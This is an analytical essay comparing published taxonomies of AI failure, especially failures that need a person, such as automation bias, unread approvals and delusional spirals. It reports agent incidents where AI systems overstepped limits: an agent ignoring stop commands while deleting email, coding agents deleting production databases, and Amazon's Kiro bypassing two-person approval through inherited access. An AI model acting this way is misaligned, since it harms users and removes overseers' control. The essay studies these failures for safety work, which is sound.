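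Chiodo and colleagues report something similar from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022. Several times, developers said that a given problem would be human error and so not their responsibility, and they placed a lot of hope in human oversight. These are anecdotes from one set of consultations, but they show how developers can treat an overseer as a reason not to fix the product.

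A weak check is worth having if the system would be good enough without it and the reviewer doesn't overturn too many correct decisions. Even a weak check catches some errors: in Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. But relying on a check can lead people to accept a worse system. Suppose an agency would normally reject any system that makes more than 100 serious errors a year, but accepts one that makes 150 because a reviewer will check the output. If the reviewer catches 20% of the errors, 120 still get through, which is more than the agency would have tolerated with no reviewer. Uber made a similar choice when it relied on the driver and delayed emergency braking.

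Another reply is that a person gives those affected someone to appeal to. This argument is stronger, because handling an appeal differs from routine review. The person who appeals can supply facts the system never had, such as proof that they repaid a debt. Contested decisions are also probably wrong more often than decisions in general, so reading them carefully is more often worthwhile. But the reviewer needs the authority to change the result, and the applicant needs to know enough about the decision to challenge it, which SCHUFA's secrecy made difficult.

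A nominal reviewer can even take away the applicant's right to contest a decision. The GDPR gives that right for solely automated decisions, so a firm that adds someone to approve every refusal could claim that Article 22 no longer applies. The applicant would then have no right under that article to ask for another person to review the decision, even though the first hadn't really decided anything. The SCHUFA ruling makes that claim harder to sustain because it looks at how strongly the decision depends on the score.

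Under Green's own proposal, before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence. For the invoice firm, this would mean testing the clerk and the program together before relying on the clerk to catch duplicates.

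## How existing taxonomies place these failures

If the invoice firm keeps a log of its failures, it could record the double payment in three ways. "The program marked a doubtful invoice 'pay'" describes the program's behaviour, "the clerk didn't look up past invoices" describes a human error, and "the firm paid twice" describes a harm. All three entries are accurate, but someone who read only one would probably look for only one kind of remedy.

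Published taxonomies of AI failure differ in their unit of classification, which is the thing they sort, such as a behaviour, an error or a harm. The choice of unit largely determines whether and where failures that need a person fit. A list of model behaviours has no obvious place for a clerk who has stopped checking the system's output, while a list of interactions does but can also include machine faults that a person merely encountered.

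### Disorders of the machine

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) describes 32 dysfunctions of AI systems in the style of a psychiatric manual. It uses psychiatry as an analogy and doesn't claim that machines suffer from mental illness. To qualify, a dysfunction must be a persistent departure from normal or intended operation, rather than an isolated error, and must significantly impair the system's function, reliability or alignment (how well it serves human intentions). It must also have a plausible cause specific to AI.

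Machine faults fit this definition well. One of the 32 faults is "Synthetic Confabulation", the invention of plausible falsehoods. Watson and Hessami illustrate it with a lawyer whose chatbot made up court decisions. Another is "Parasitic Hyperempathy", in which a system puts the user's comfort before accuracy, much as a sycophantic model does. Overreliance, automation bias and approval fatigue are missing, as one would expect from a list of machine faults.

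"Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome" fits less easily. Watson and Hessami define it as a delusion that an AI and a user, or two AIs, build together and reinforce in each other. When it involves a user, it is a delusional spiral. They class the syndrome as a "memetic" dysfunction, in which a system fails to resist or filter harmful ideas.

The comparison covers only the user's influence on the chatbot, as when a chatbot fails to filter out a user's false theory and takes it up. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, the chatbot also influenced the user, and it influenced its own later messages most of all. When the false idea comes from the chatbot, the user needs to resist it.

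The entry also fits the definition poorly. Under "training factors", Watson and Hessami list a bias towards agreeing with users and a "delusion-prone user", but proneness to delusion is a trait of the user, not of the AI or its training. The chatbot's half of the conversation does depart from intended operation, since no developer intends a chatbot to feed delusions, and an engineer can reproduce that half with a script. But the spiral also requires the user's growing conviction, which does not belong in a list of machine disorders.

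Watson and Hessami expect the syndrome in systems of medium to high autonomy, but their example, the chatbot that encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail to attack the Queen, only exchanged messages with him. They also list a "Synthetic Mysticism Disorder", in which an AI and its users jointly build a story about the AI becoming conscious. Roughly half of the harmful chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected included discussions of AI sentience, so many of those conversations could receive either diagnosis. Watson and Hessami accept that their categories overlap.

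M-CARE, Jeong's set of case reports, also describes machines but sorts their problems by cause. Jeong uses "Core" for a model's weights and training, and "Shell" for the instructions, environment and infrastructure around it. Two models may both make things up, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its instructions push it to answer even when it is unsure. A developer would have to retrain the first model but could fix the second by rewriting its instructions.

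Jeong's five categories cover side effects of training on human feedback, instructions that override a model's defaults, problems of context and memory, problems of identity and adaptability, and a mixed group that includes behaviour under stress. The categories are based on 20 cases, only one of which was tested in a controlled experiment. In that experiment, instructions reversed a model's usual cooperative behaviour. The effect was strong in a game of trust (0.75 on Jeong's index) and slight in chess (0.10). Nobody has independently replicated any of the cases, and Jeong calls the classification a working hypothesis.

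Separating the model from its instructions is useful for hybrid failures too. In the invoice example, the firm would know to check the program's settings instead of retraining a program that already recognises duplicates. But none of the 13 sections in an M-CARE report is for the user, although one is for the model's own account of its behaviour. The clerk's habits could appear only in the narrative summary or as part of the model's environment.

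### The part that failed

Chiodo and colleagues start from an arrangement that already includes a person and ask which part of it failed. Their five categories run from the least human to the most:

- *Machine components*: biased or wrong outputs, unexpected inputs, made-up facts.
- *Process and workflow*: too little time to react, late warnings, unrealistic expectations of the person.
- *Human–machine interface*: incomprehensible outputs, confusing screens, too little training.
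- *Human component*: fatigue, automation bias, lack of courage.
- *Exogenous circumstances*: unreasonable laws, political pressure, inappropriate workplace requirements.

The categories came from the ethics consultations with start-ups, whose developers tended to treat any problem outside the technology as human error. Chiodo and colleagues divided those problems into four categories and compared the result with published research. The colour and lettering of a warning message, for example, belong to the interface, so a user who overlooks a faint grey warning is not simply careless.

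The paper applies all five categories to the Uber crash. The software didn't recognise the pedestrian, and the workflow gave the driver almost no time to react. The interface allowed the driver to watch a video, and the driver was inattentive. For the last category, the paper says the law failed to hold Uber accountable, which is an exaggeration. Applying the five categories still points to several possible repairs, whereas "human error" would suggest only one.

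If a serious failure usually involves all five categories, they work better as a checklist than as a way to tell failures apart. Chiodo and colleagues seem to intend this use, since they warn designers that ignoring a whole category is likely to lead to failure. They also want designers to consider the categories together with the type of arrangement. They expect fatigue and automation bias to matter most in trivial monitoring, while an endpoint action depends heavily on the interface because the outcome is determined by one decision.

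The categories overlap in places. The full list places a poor safety culture under exogenous circumstances, but the crash analysis classifies the lack of a supportive safety culture as a workflow failure. Automation bias is listed under the human component, although people can show it only when they have an automated suggestion to follow.

Sorting failures by part is also awkward when no single part is clearly at fault. In the double payment, the program followed its settings, and the clerk reasonably assumed that it was comparing invoices. The closest category is probably "unrealistic expectations", under workflow. Chiodo and colleagues' scheme leaves out raters who reward flattering answers during training, because it covers only people who take part while a system is in use.

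### Breakdowns between a person and an agent

Wang and colleagues set out to classify what happened between an AI agent and the people using or encountering it, and they treated errors, harms and risks as different things. They also wanted to draw their categories from real failures, whereas some earlier schemes came from imagined threats or staged experiments.

They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents by product name, tag and title, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then excluded 135 that didn't involve an agent, 52 in which no failure or harm had occurred, and 68 in which the harm had not arisen in an interaction, such as disputes over training data, which left 695. They also checked 280 of the records their searches had not returned and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter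 of those that qualified. All 23 fitted the existing categories, though.

Two researchers built the categories by writing short descriptions of what had broken down in 200 of the incidents and grouping similar incidents. They split a group when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, and merged groups that described the same breakdown from different positions. After more than 16 rounds of revision, they had 12 failure modes in three stages. An incident can have several failure modes, and the average is about 1.6.

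In the table below, "low" means the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and "high" means the agent took the lead. The last column applies the test for a machine fault to the typical incidents. This is a rough judgement and does not come from Wang and colleagues.

| Failure mode | Low | High | Could an engineer reproduce it without a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *During interaction* | | | |
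| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | No, only the agent's false claims |
| Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | Partly |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | Partly |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | Mostly |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | Mostly |
| *When wrong* | | | |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | The error, but not the missed check |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | Mostly |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | Mostly |
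| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | Mostly |
| *Over time* | | | |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | Partly |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | Mostly |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | No |

Many of the incidents didn't need a person to occur, even though most of the definitions require one by mentioning something that users can't see, know or do. The most common mode, "boundary violation", means that the agent did more than the user understood they had delegated. In one case, an Asian student at MIT asked Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In another, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Both are machine faults that an engineer could test for by submitting the same photo or request and seeing whether the agent oversteps again.

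The same goes for many failures of control. An employee at Meta repeatedly told an OpenClaw agent to stop deleting her email, but it deleted more than 200 messages before she reached her computer and ended the process. An engineer could test for this failure by sending the stop commands from a script. A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. An engineer could time this with nobody watching, but the standard for passing the test still comes from people, because nine seconds is too short only in relation to how quickly they react.

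Other incidents combine a machine fault with a hybrid failure. Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department containing references an AI tool had made up, and an academic outside the firm spotted them after publication. The false references are a machine fault, and the firm's failure to catch them is overreliance. Wang and colleagues record the case as an undetected failure, which describes the missed check but not the reason for it.

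Dependency needs a person by definition. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months died when his car hit a lorry. During 37 minutes of automated driving, he had kept his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds, despite 13 warnings. Drift seems to need a partner. Over three weeks, customers persuaded a Claude agent running an office vending business to cut its prices to zero and give away stock until the business went broke. The agent drifted because others persuaded it, but another AI might have been able to do the same.

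The taxonomy therefore doesn't separate hybrid failures from machine faults, and its screening didn't exclude failures that could have occurred without the person. This is reasonable for its purpose, because a designer deciding whether to add a stop button cares about what users can do when an agent misbehaves, whatever the cause.

The finding that all 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy is also weaker evidence about agents than it may seem. Wang and colleagues call it "a property of the taxonomy rather than a claim about agents". About 65% of the incidents involved low autonomy. The researchers repeatedly revised their definitions until they fitted incidents at both levels, and categories that broad will tend to appear at both.

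People had no time to intervene in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others, while dependency appeared in 2% of the high-autonomy incidents and 11% of the others. This makes sense because an agent that acts alone can finish before anyone responds, and people can become attached to a chatbot that only talks. But the databases contain only what journalists and others chose to report, and the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent. Wang and colleagues therefore don't treat the counts as estimates of how often each failure happens.

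### Risks with a person in them

Organisations that manage AI often work from lists of risks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a general framework for managing AI risks in 2023. The framework's companion document for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), defines 12 risks. One is "Human-AI Configuration", which covers arrangements or interactions that lead a person to treat an AI as human, rely on it too much, avoid it unreasonably, follow it out of automation bias, or become emotionally entangled with it.

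This describes hybrid failure fairly directly. It covers both overreliance and underreliance, and the word "configuration" points to how someone has set up the work, which is where the invoice firm went wrong. The difficulty is that a footnote groups Human-AI Configuration with misuse, alongside help with building chemical weapons. In that footnote, NIST suggests one possible way to divide the 12 risks, into technical faults, "misuse by humans (or malicious use)", and risks to society.

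Parasuraman and Riley also used "misuse" for overreliance, without implying malice. But a manager who finds automation bias under "malicious use" may conclude that the remedy is to restrain or discipline users, even though the clerk in the invoice example wasn't misusing anything. NIST does make the grouping optional, acknowledge in the footnote that some risks cut across the groups, and separately recognise in the main text risks that result from interactions between a person and an AI system.

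NIST also varies its unit of classification. It labels some risks by their outcome, some by their source and some by what they affect. "Confabulation", for example, is the production of confident falsehoods "by which users may be misled or deceived". The falsehood is a machine fault, but the definition includes its possible effect on a person, so a case in which someone believes a made-up fact could count under Confabulation, Human-AI Configuration or both.

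*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is a database, based at MIT, of risks taken from other people's lists. The 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Each entry is a risk as someone has described it, classified by cause and by the kind of harm or hazard involved.

A coder chooses one entity as the cause of each risk: "Human", "AI" or "Other". "Other" covers risks that arise from interaction between people and AI rather than from either alone, which is close to the definition of a hybrid failure, but it also covers risks whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified. About 21% of the coded risks, or some 310, are in this category, compared with 42% under "AI" and 38% under "Human". The 21% figure doesn't show how many of those risks need both parties and how many were only described vaguely. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks emerge from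 interaction and that the documents they drew on rarely explained how.

The classification by harm and hazard has seven domains. One is human-computer interaction, which is divided into "overreliance and unsafe use" and "loss of human agency and autonomy". The first includes emotional dependence, inappropriate expectations, using AI in a medical emergency, and criminals exploiting a user's trust. These are very different failures. A person who trusts a wrong diagnosis needs a way to check it, which would not help someone who has stopped seeing friends because of a companion app.

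Studies that use the repository's categories have the same breadth. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies are responding to AI risks, sorts their statements by domain. Its human-computer interaction category includes both a warning from Palantir that a person supervising a self-driving car can make an emergency worse if they have been inactive for a long time, and a rule from SAP that its AI must not encourage users' affection. The subdomains can also be hard to distinguish. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent commenting under overreliance described a gradual erosion of human agency, which is nearly the title of the other subdomain.

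The entry also combines a kind of reliance with its results, such as weakened social ties. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this in their taxonomy of relational risks by listing behaviours and harms separately.

### One arrest in six schemes

In October 2017, Facebook's automatic translator turned "good morning" in an Arabic post into "attack them" in Hebrew, and police arrested the person who posted it. Watson and Hessami include the case among the vignettes they used to try out their diagnoses.

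The mistranslation is a machine fault, since an engineer could enter the same phrase and get the same result. People were needed only for the harm, because police had to make the arrest. If the police acted on the translation without checking the original, that was overreliance, which needs a person by definition. Watson and Hessami don't mention whether an officer who could read Arabic looked at the post, so the overreliance is likely but inferred.

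Watson and Hessami offer three possible diagnoses, all of them machine dysfunctions. The other placements in the table follow from the schemes' definitions and are open to argument.

| Scheme | The mistranslation | The decision to arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and Hessami | Probably "Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection" (seeing false patterns) | No place |
| Jeong | Probably a problem in the Core | No place |
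| Chiodo and colleagues | Machine components | Human component, and perhaps workflow |
| Wang and colleagues | The error in "Failure goes undetected" | The missed check in the same mode |
| NIST | Confabulation | Human-AI Configuration |
| Slattery and colleagues | False information, or lack of capability | Overreliance and unsafe use |

The schemes that describe only the machine lead to one remedy, a better translator. That would help, but every translator makes some mistakes, and the police could also have protected the person who wrote the post by asking an Arabic speaker to read two words. An investigator using the categories of Chiodo and colleagues or NIST would also have a reason to ask about police procedure.

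The case also fits poorly in a list of disorders. Watson and Hessami require a dysfunction to be persistent and go beyond isolated errors, but the vignette describes a single wrong translation. A diagnosis would require knowing whether the translator often translated harmless phrases as threats.

Wang and colleagues' scheme might screen out the case, because a program that only translates posts may not count as an agent. If the case were included, one failure mode would cover both the error and the failure to notice it. That failure mode describes the sequence well but doesn't indicate whether to fix the translator or the checking.

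The repository's coding by cause is the least stable, because the rules allow only one answer and coders can disagree about the cause. A coder who sees the translation as the cause would choose "AI", one who sees the arrest as the cause would choose "Human", and one who thinks it took both would choose "Other". The coding by domain has less of this problem, because a risk can belong to several domains at once.

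### Whether coders agree

A taxonomy is of little use for comparing incidents if two people put the same incident in different places. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that two coders agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

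Wang and colleagues report the best figures for agreement between coders. Two of them independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the collection. Their agreement (κ) on the 12 failure modes ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for an unclear agent role, and was 0.95 on the level of autonomy. In an earlier check on 50 candidates, κ was 0.85 for whether an incident belonged in the collection.

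The lowest κ, 0.74 for drift, is respectable but based on few cases. Drift occurs in 8% of all incidents. If it was as common in the sample, only about 11 sampled incidents involved it, and two coders who assigned it at random at that rate would agree 85% of the time, mostly by both leaving it out. A κ of 0.74 would then mean that the actual coders agreed on about 96% of the sample and disagreed on about five incidents.

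The two coders had developed the definitions themselves, over many rounds of discussion. Their agreement shows that they understood the categories in the same way, but not that a safety officer who had only read the definitions would use them similarly. It also concerns which breakdowns an incident involved, not whether the failure needed a person.

Slattery and colleagues say they haven't tested whether independent users can classify new risks reliably with their scheme. They also note that having two people extract and code each risk separately would have reduced the chance of errors. Reliability testing is most needed for the "Other" category, because coders could all assign a risk to it while disagreeing about whether the risk was interactive or just unclear.

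Watson and Hessami did test other people, inviting professional colleagues to diagnose 20 vignettes, including the mistranslation. Twelve took part, three of whom described themselves as experts. For each vignette, they chose the best of three diagnoses. On average, they chose the most popular answer 83.8% of the time, which Watson and Hessami take as a sign that the categories are intuitive and distinct.

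The 83.8% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it measures how often participants chose whichever answer was most popular among them. If all 12 had guessed at random, the most popular answer would still have received about 48% of the votes on average. If they had all ruled out the same option and guessed between the other two, it would have received about 61%. A sensible baseline is therefore somewhere between 48% and 61%, well above the 33% that three choices might suggest. Participants also chose among only three diagnoses, while someone using the full scheme has to choose among 32.

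Many of the vignettes also gave away the answer, so a participant could match the wording without understanding the categories. One ends with researchers concluding that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of its three options is "Lies about its own reasoning process". Another describes a chatbot "expressing fear of deletion", with the option "Expresses fear of being shut down or deleted". The mistranslation vignette describes the error as an "apophenic causal leap", and apophenia means seeing patterns that aren't there.

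Watson and Hessami also report a κ of 0.70 for one pair of experts. If the two would agree on a third of the answers by chance, they agreed on 16 of the 20 vignettes. With so few vignettes, the true κ could plausibly be from about 0.4 to above 0.9.

The most serious weakness for hybrid failures is the set of answer options. A participant who thought the arrest was mainly a police failure couldn't say so, because every option was a machine dysfunction and there was no "none of these". Agreement among participants therefore can't show that the machine was the source of the failure. In another vignette, an engineer founds a church to worship AI. No AI system does anything in the vignette, but participants still had to choose one of three machine dysfunctions, including "Covert Capability Concealment".

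## What a taxonomy can do with failures that need a person

Someone designing a new taxonomy doesn't have to classify every failure as a machine dysfunction. Three invented cases help compare the alternatives.

- *A wrong suggestion accepted.* A doctor thinks a mole looks dangerous, but a program labels it harmless, and the doctor sends the patient home. The mole is a melanoma.
- *An approval given unread.* A developer has approved 60 requests from a coding agent in one afternoon. The developer approves the next one without reading it, and the agent deletes a folder of customer records.
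- *A delusional spiral.* An office worker asks a chatbot every evening for three weeks whether their manager is plotting to fire them, and the chatbot keeps finding signs of a plot. The worker becomes certain and resigns, although the manager had no such plan.

The designer of a taxonomy has at least six options for failures that need a person. They could leave these failures out, list a tendency of the machine, list an error by the person, or give interactions their own class. They could also record the machine's part, the person's part and the arrangement separately, or classify the failure of control that allowed the harm.

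### Leaving the failures out

A taxonomy that covers only machine faults has a clear boundary. An engineer can reproduce every fault in it without recruiting participants, and a developer can try to fix each one. It would list the mole case as a wrong label, with nothing about the doctor.

Psychiatrists have had a similar argument about the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's list of diagnoses. They disagreed over whether it should include disorders of a relationship, such as severe conflict in a couple, as well as disorders of a single patient. In *Relational Diagnoses and the DSM*, Heru opposed including relationship disorders because she didn't want to label families as ill. She thought clinicians could use a separate scale to measure how well a family functions, without defining a disease.

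Marianne Wamboldt, the child psychiatrist Heru was talking to, replied that many therapists won't think about relationships if the manual leaves them out. She added that many insurers won't pay to treat a problem that isn't in the manual, so family members receive another diagnosis to get therapy.

Something similar could happen with AI incidents. If a firm's only list contains machine faults, an employee reporting the unread approval will probably file it under "agent deleted files". The firm may then repair the agent but keep sending people too many approval requests. Heru called Wamboldt's claim about therapists unproven, and nobody seems to have tested the same claim about incident reports. A list of machine faults also does little harm if the firm keeps a second list for everything else, just as Heru wanted clinicians to use a separate scale.

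### Listing the machine's tendency

A designer can limit a taxonomy to machines and still mention the person as the condition under which a tendency appears. The entry for the spiral might be "confirms a user's suspicions", with a suspicious user as the trigger. A developer can test for this with a script before release, and one fix to the model reaches every user.

This option works less well for the other two cases. One wrong label reflects a tendency only if the program often mislabels similar moles. The unread approval may involve no unusual tendency in the agent, unless its requests are especially frequent or easy to skim.

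Calling one party the trigger also means deciding who influenced whom. Psychiatrists faced this problem when classifying shared delusions, or *folie à deux*. *Folie À Trois*, a case report, explains that the fourth edition of psychiatry's diagnostic manual (DSM-IV) had a diagnosis for the person who took on the other's delusion. It assigned the disorder to that person and treated the other as part of the circumstances.

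Clinicians can find it hard to tell the two apart. *Shared Psychotic Disorder with Sexual Delusions* notes that the influence can be circular, and that the person who took on the delusion sometimes becomes the one who passes it on. *Shared Delusion* adds that the usual picture of a "strong" person influencing a "weak" one may misrepresent some cases, such as a child who passes a delusion to a parent. In the office worker's case, the worker supplied the suspicion and the chatbot supplied reasons for it, so two coders could easily disagree about whether the worker or the chatbot was the trigger.

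DSM-5, the 2013 edition, dropped shared delusion as a separate diagnosis. Clinicians can now record "delusional symptoms in the partner of an individual with delusional disorder" within a broader category for other psychotic disorders. This change doesn't show that the mutual influence was unreal. *Speaking to no one*, a 2026 paper, argues that the idea behind the old diagnosis is still useful, because a relationship can sustain a delusion by reinforcing it and shutting out contradiction. It applies this idea to chatbots without claiming that they believe anything.

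### Listing the person's error

The taxonomy could instead contain entries such as "accepted a wrong suggestion" and "approved without reading". Researchers have studied such errors for decades and can measure them, for example by planting mistakes. The entries also accurately describe the first two cases, in which the doctor gave up a correct judgement and the developer didn't read the request.

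An investigator who has found a person's error may stop looking for other causes. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), points out that nothing in a chain of events marks where an investigator should stop tracing it backwards. An investigator who wants to assign blame often stops at the first suitable person or thing. Leveson examined reports on aerospace accidents involving software and found that most stopped after assigning blame, usually to the operators, without explaining why the operators had made their errors.

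The loss of an American Airlines plane near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how much this leaves out. The pilot wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the navigation computer. The computer took this to mean Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of this one step, including these:

- The pilot didn't check what the change would do to the flight path.
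- The chart identified Rozo as "R", but the computer required the full name.
- The computer didn't warn the pilot that the first beacon on its list wasn't the nearest one.
- The airline hadn't warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers.
- No worldwide standard covered the databases in such computers.

Each explanation could plausibly account for the turn on its own. Coders who have to choose one may disagree, or they may all choose "pilot error" because the pilot acted last. If they all chose pilot error, they would score well on a reliability test, but their label would lead most readers to overlook the chart and the computer.

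The rules for medical devices offer a way to record the event without first assigning blame. IEC 62366-1, the international standard on the usability of these devices, uses the term "use error" where people often say "user error". A use error is something a person did or failed to do that led to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The manufacturer must consider whether the device's design made the error likely, and must evaluate the design with users before selling the device.

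The standard has a separate category, "abnormal use", for deliberate departures from normal use that the manufacturer could not reasonably prevent through the design of the interface. "Use error" seems the better description of a developer choosing not to read a request, even though the choice is deliberate, because a product that asks for approval 61 times in an afternoon could be designed to ask less often.

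The term is less helpful for the spiral. The office worker used the chatbot as its maker intended, by typing questions and reading the answers, and no single message was clearly a mistake. Changing the word also doesn't stop a manager from reprimanding the clerk, the doctor or the developer, so it helps only if someone examines the design first.

### Giving interactions their own class

In the invoice example, the clerk and the program each did well alone. That is the best argument for a class of interaction failures. The Committee on the Family of the Group for the Advancement of Psychiatry made the same argument about families in *A model for the classification and diagnosis of relational disorders*. It argued that a couple can be severely dysfunctional even when neither partner has a severe mental illness, and proposed adding such disorders to DSM-IV's main list, with specific criteria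 for each.

Comparing how someone behaves in different relationships can suggest where a problem lies. If a parent is withdrawn from one child but not from another, the problem may lie in that relationship. If the parent is withdrawn from both, it more likely lies in the parent. A developer could use the same reasoning by giving one chatbot to many users and several chatbots to each user. If nearly every user of one chatbot becomes more convinced of false suspicions, the chatbot is the more likely source. If this happens only in certain pairings, the case for an interaction class is stronger.

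Psychiatric evidence suggests that clear definitions may answer the common objection that such classes are too vague for people to apply consistently. *Relationship problems and the DSM* (Heyman, Slep and colleagues, 2009) notes that DSM-IV included relational problems but gave no criteria for them. When researchers wrote criteria for the maltreatment of partners and children and clinicians used them widely, agreement (κ) ranged from 0.66 to 0.89. Heyman and colleagues say that DSM diagnoses of individuals had never reached such levels.

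Those figures probably overstate how reliably relational problems in general can be identified. Maltreatment is something one person does to another, which should be easier to establish than a spiral to which both parties contribute. High agreement also doesn't show that a problem belongs in a list of disorders. Wamboldt, Kaslow and Reiss (2015), in *Description of Relational Processes*, report that DSM-5 included more reliable definitions of relational processes. But the manual kept relational problems in a chapter on conditions that may need a clinician's attention but are not mental disorders. A list of machine dysfunctions could similarly include an annex of interaction failures with its own criteria.

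An interaction class can also suggest a remedy that isn't apparent from a description of one party. According to *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, the original nineteenth-century account of *folie à deux* held that the second person's delusion fades quickly once the two people are apart. The equivalent advice to the office worker would be to stop talking to the chatbot. But Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005) say in *Folie à deux* that most patients need several treatments, such as separation, antipsychotic drugs and therapy. Separation from a chatbot may likewise fail to help someone whose delusion has another cause.

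If the class is too broad, it won't help anyone choose a remedy. Heru gives the example of "expressed emotion", a measure of how relatives behave towards a patient. Research in Japan found that families high in criticism needed different treatment from families high in overinvolvement. Similarly, "human–AI interaction failure" could cover both the doctor who trusts one wrong label and the worker who returns to a chatbot every night, but the same remedy probably wouldn't help both.

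A broad class can also grow to include everything else. In *Personality Disorders as Relational Disorders*, Zavlis proposes treating even personality disorders as disorders of relating, and supports this with computer simulations. A reader objected that the simulations assumed personality problems were relational and so couldn't test that claim. A taxonomy designer who assumes that every AI failure is an interaction couldn't test that assumption either, because even a misread invoice would count as an interaction once somebody looked at it.

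Calling the spiral "mutual" also risks dividing blame too evenly, because it may suggest that the worker and the chatbot's developer are equally responsible. Readers may draw that conclusion even if the entry only describes how two parties influenced each other.

### Recording each part separately

A record can have one field for what the machine did, one for what the person did and one for how the work was arranged, so the coder doesn't have to choose a single cause. In the invoice case, the coder could enter "followed its settings" for the program and "relied on the program's comparison" for the clerk, and record the main problem in the field for the arrangement.

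*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a method of this kind for use while engineers are still designing a system. The analyst draws the steps that the person and the machine each take, marks every point where information passes between them, and asks what could go wrong there. The analyst then traces each possible failure to its causes and effects.

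Their example is an invented airport where an AI system recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. An aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, and the system recommends a place for it in the queue. One entry in their analysis looks roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Machine's stage | Deciding |
| Person's stage | Observing |
| Direction | Machine to person |
| General failure | The person can't understand the output in time |
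| Specific failure | The recommendation is incomprehensible to the controller |

Larwood and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the data are unlike anything the designers planned for, or because small changes in the data keep altering the recommendation. They add that after several such failures, the controller may ignore the system altogether or follow its recommendations without understanding them. The first error is underreliance and the second is possibly overreliance, so a taxonomy that listed only the person's error would separate them even though they have the same source.

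The fields also lead to different repairs. Engineers could have the system warn the controller when conditions approach its design limits. The airport could teach controllers when to trust the system, and could watch for unusual patterns in which recommendations they accept. Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method on a hypothetical system, so it is still unclear how many real failures the method would catch.

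More fields give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each of three fields, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on the whole record only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This matters less when one field is enough, as when someone counting unread approvals needs only the field for the person's part. Psychiatry's experience is still a reason for caution, because DSM-IV had clinicians assess patients on five separate axes and DSM-5 abandoned the system.

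Separate fields are hardest to fill in for a spiral. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026) summarises a typology by Flathers and colleagues, which sorts these cases by the AI's role. The AI can be a catalyst for a new delusion, an amplifier of an existing one, a coauthor of a harmful story, or the object of the delusion. To choose between "catalyst" and "amplifier", a coder has to know what the user believed beforehand, which may not be clear from a chat log. A field for the AI's role therefore needs an "unknown" value and should allow more than one role to be selected.

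### Classifying the failure of control

All the options so far describe what the machine, the person or the pair did. Leveson would start from what should have prevented the harm. She distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from *system accidents*, which arise from the way components interact. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its components met their specifications, but the designers had not planned for, or had misunderstood, the effects of the components' interactions.

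A safeguard can add interactions of this kind. NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, so that one could protect against errors in the other. Leveson reports that every software problem in those tests came from the program that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. Something similar happened at the invoice firm when it added a clerk to a program that already held duplicates.

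*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst first states a *constraint*, something the system must always or never do. A *controller*, which can be a person or a program, acts to keep the system within the constraint. The controller relies on a *process model*, a picture of what the system is currently doing, and on feedback to keep that picture accurate. Losses occur when interactions among the parts violate the constraint, even if no part has broken.

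For the invoice firm, the constraint is that it must never pay the same bill twice. The clerk is a controller whose process model includes the belief that the program handles duplicates. The program's feedback is only the word "pay" and a confidence score, so the clerk can't learn from it that a similar invoice exists. This analysis suggests showing the earlier invoice beside the new one, regardless of who is blamed for the payment.

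Leveson also argues that most accidents follow a change in the assumptions that a safe design depended on. The firm assumed that the clerk would keep looking up past invoices. It could have written that assumption down and counted the lookups each week, and the count would have fallen before any supplier sent a duplicate.

Controls can also fail when authority passes from a person to an agent. Wang and colleagues describe an incident at Amazon in December 2025, when an engineer assigned Amazon's Kiro coding agent to fix a bug. Amazon normally required two people to approve a change to a live system, but the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed this requirement. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. "Person's error" would be an odd label for this failure, because the second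 approver never had a decision to make.

The method is hard for an investigator to apply. Leveson sorts causes into three levels: the events themselves, the conditions that led directly to them, and the systemic reasons for those conditions. For the unread approval, these might be the deleted folder, the hurried click, and a firm that set tight deadlines and required approval of every command. An outsider reading a news report would usually learn only about the events. Two analysts might also describe the firm's controls differently, which would make it hard to combine their incident counts.

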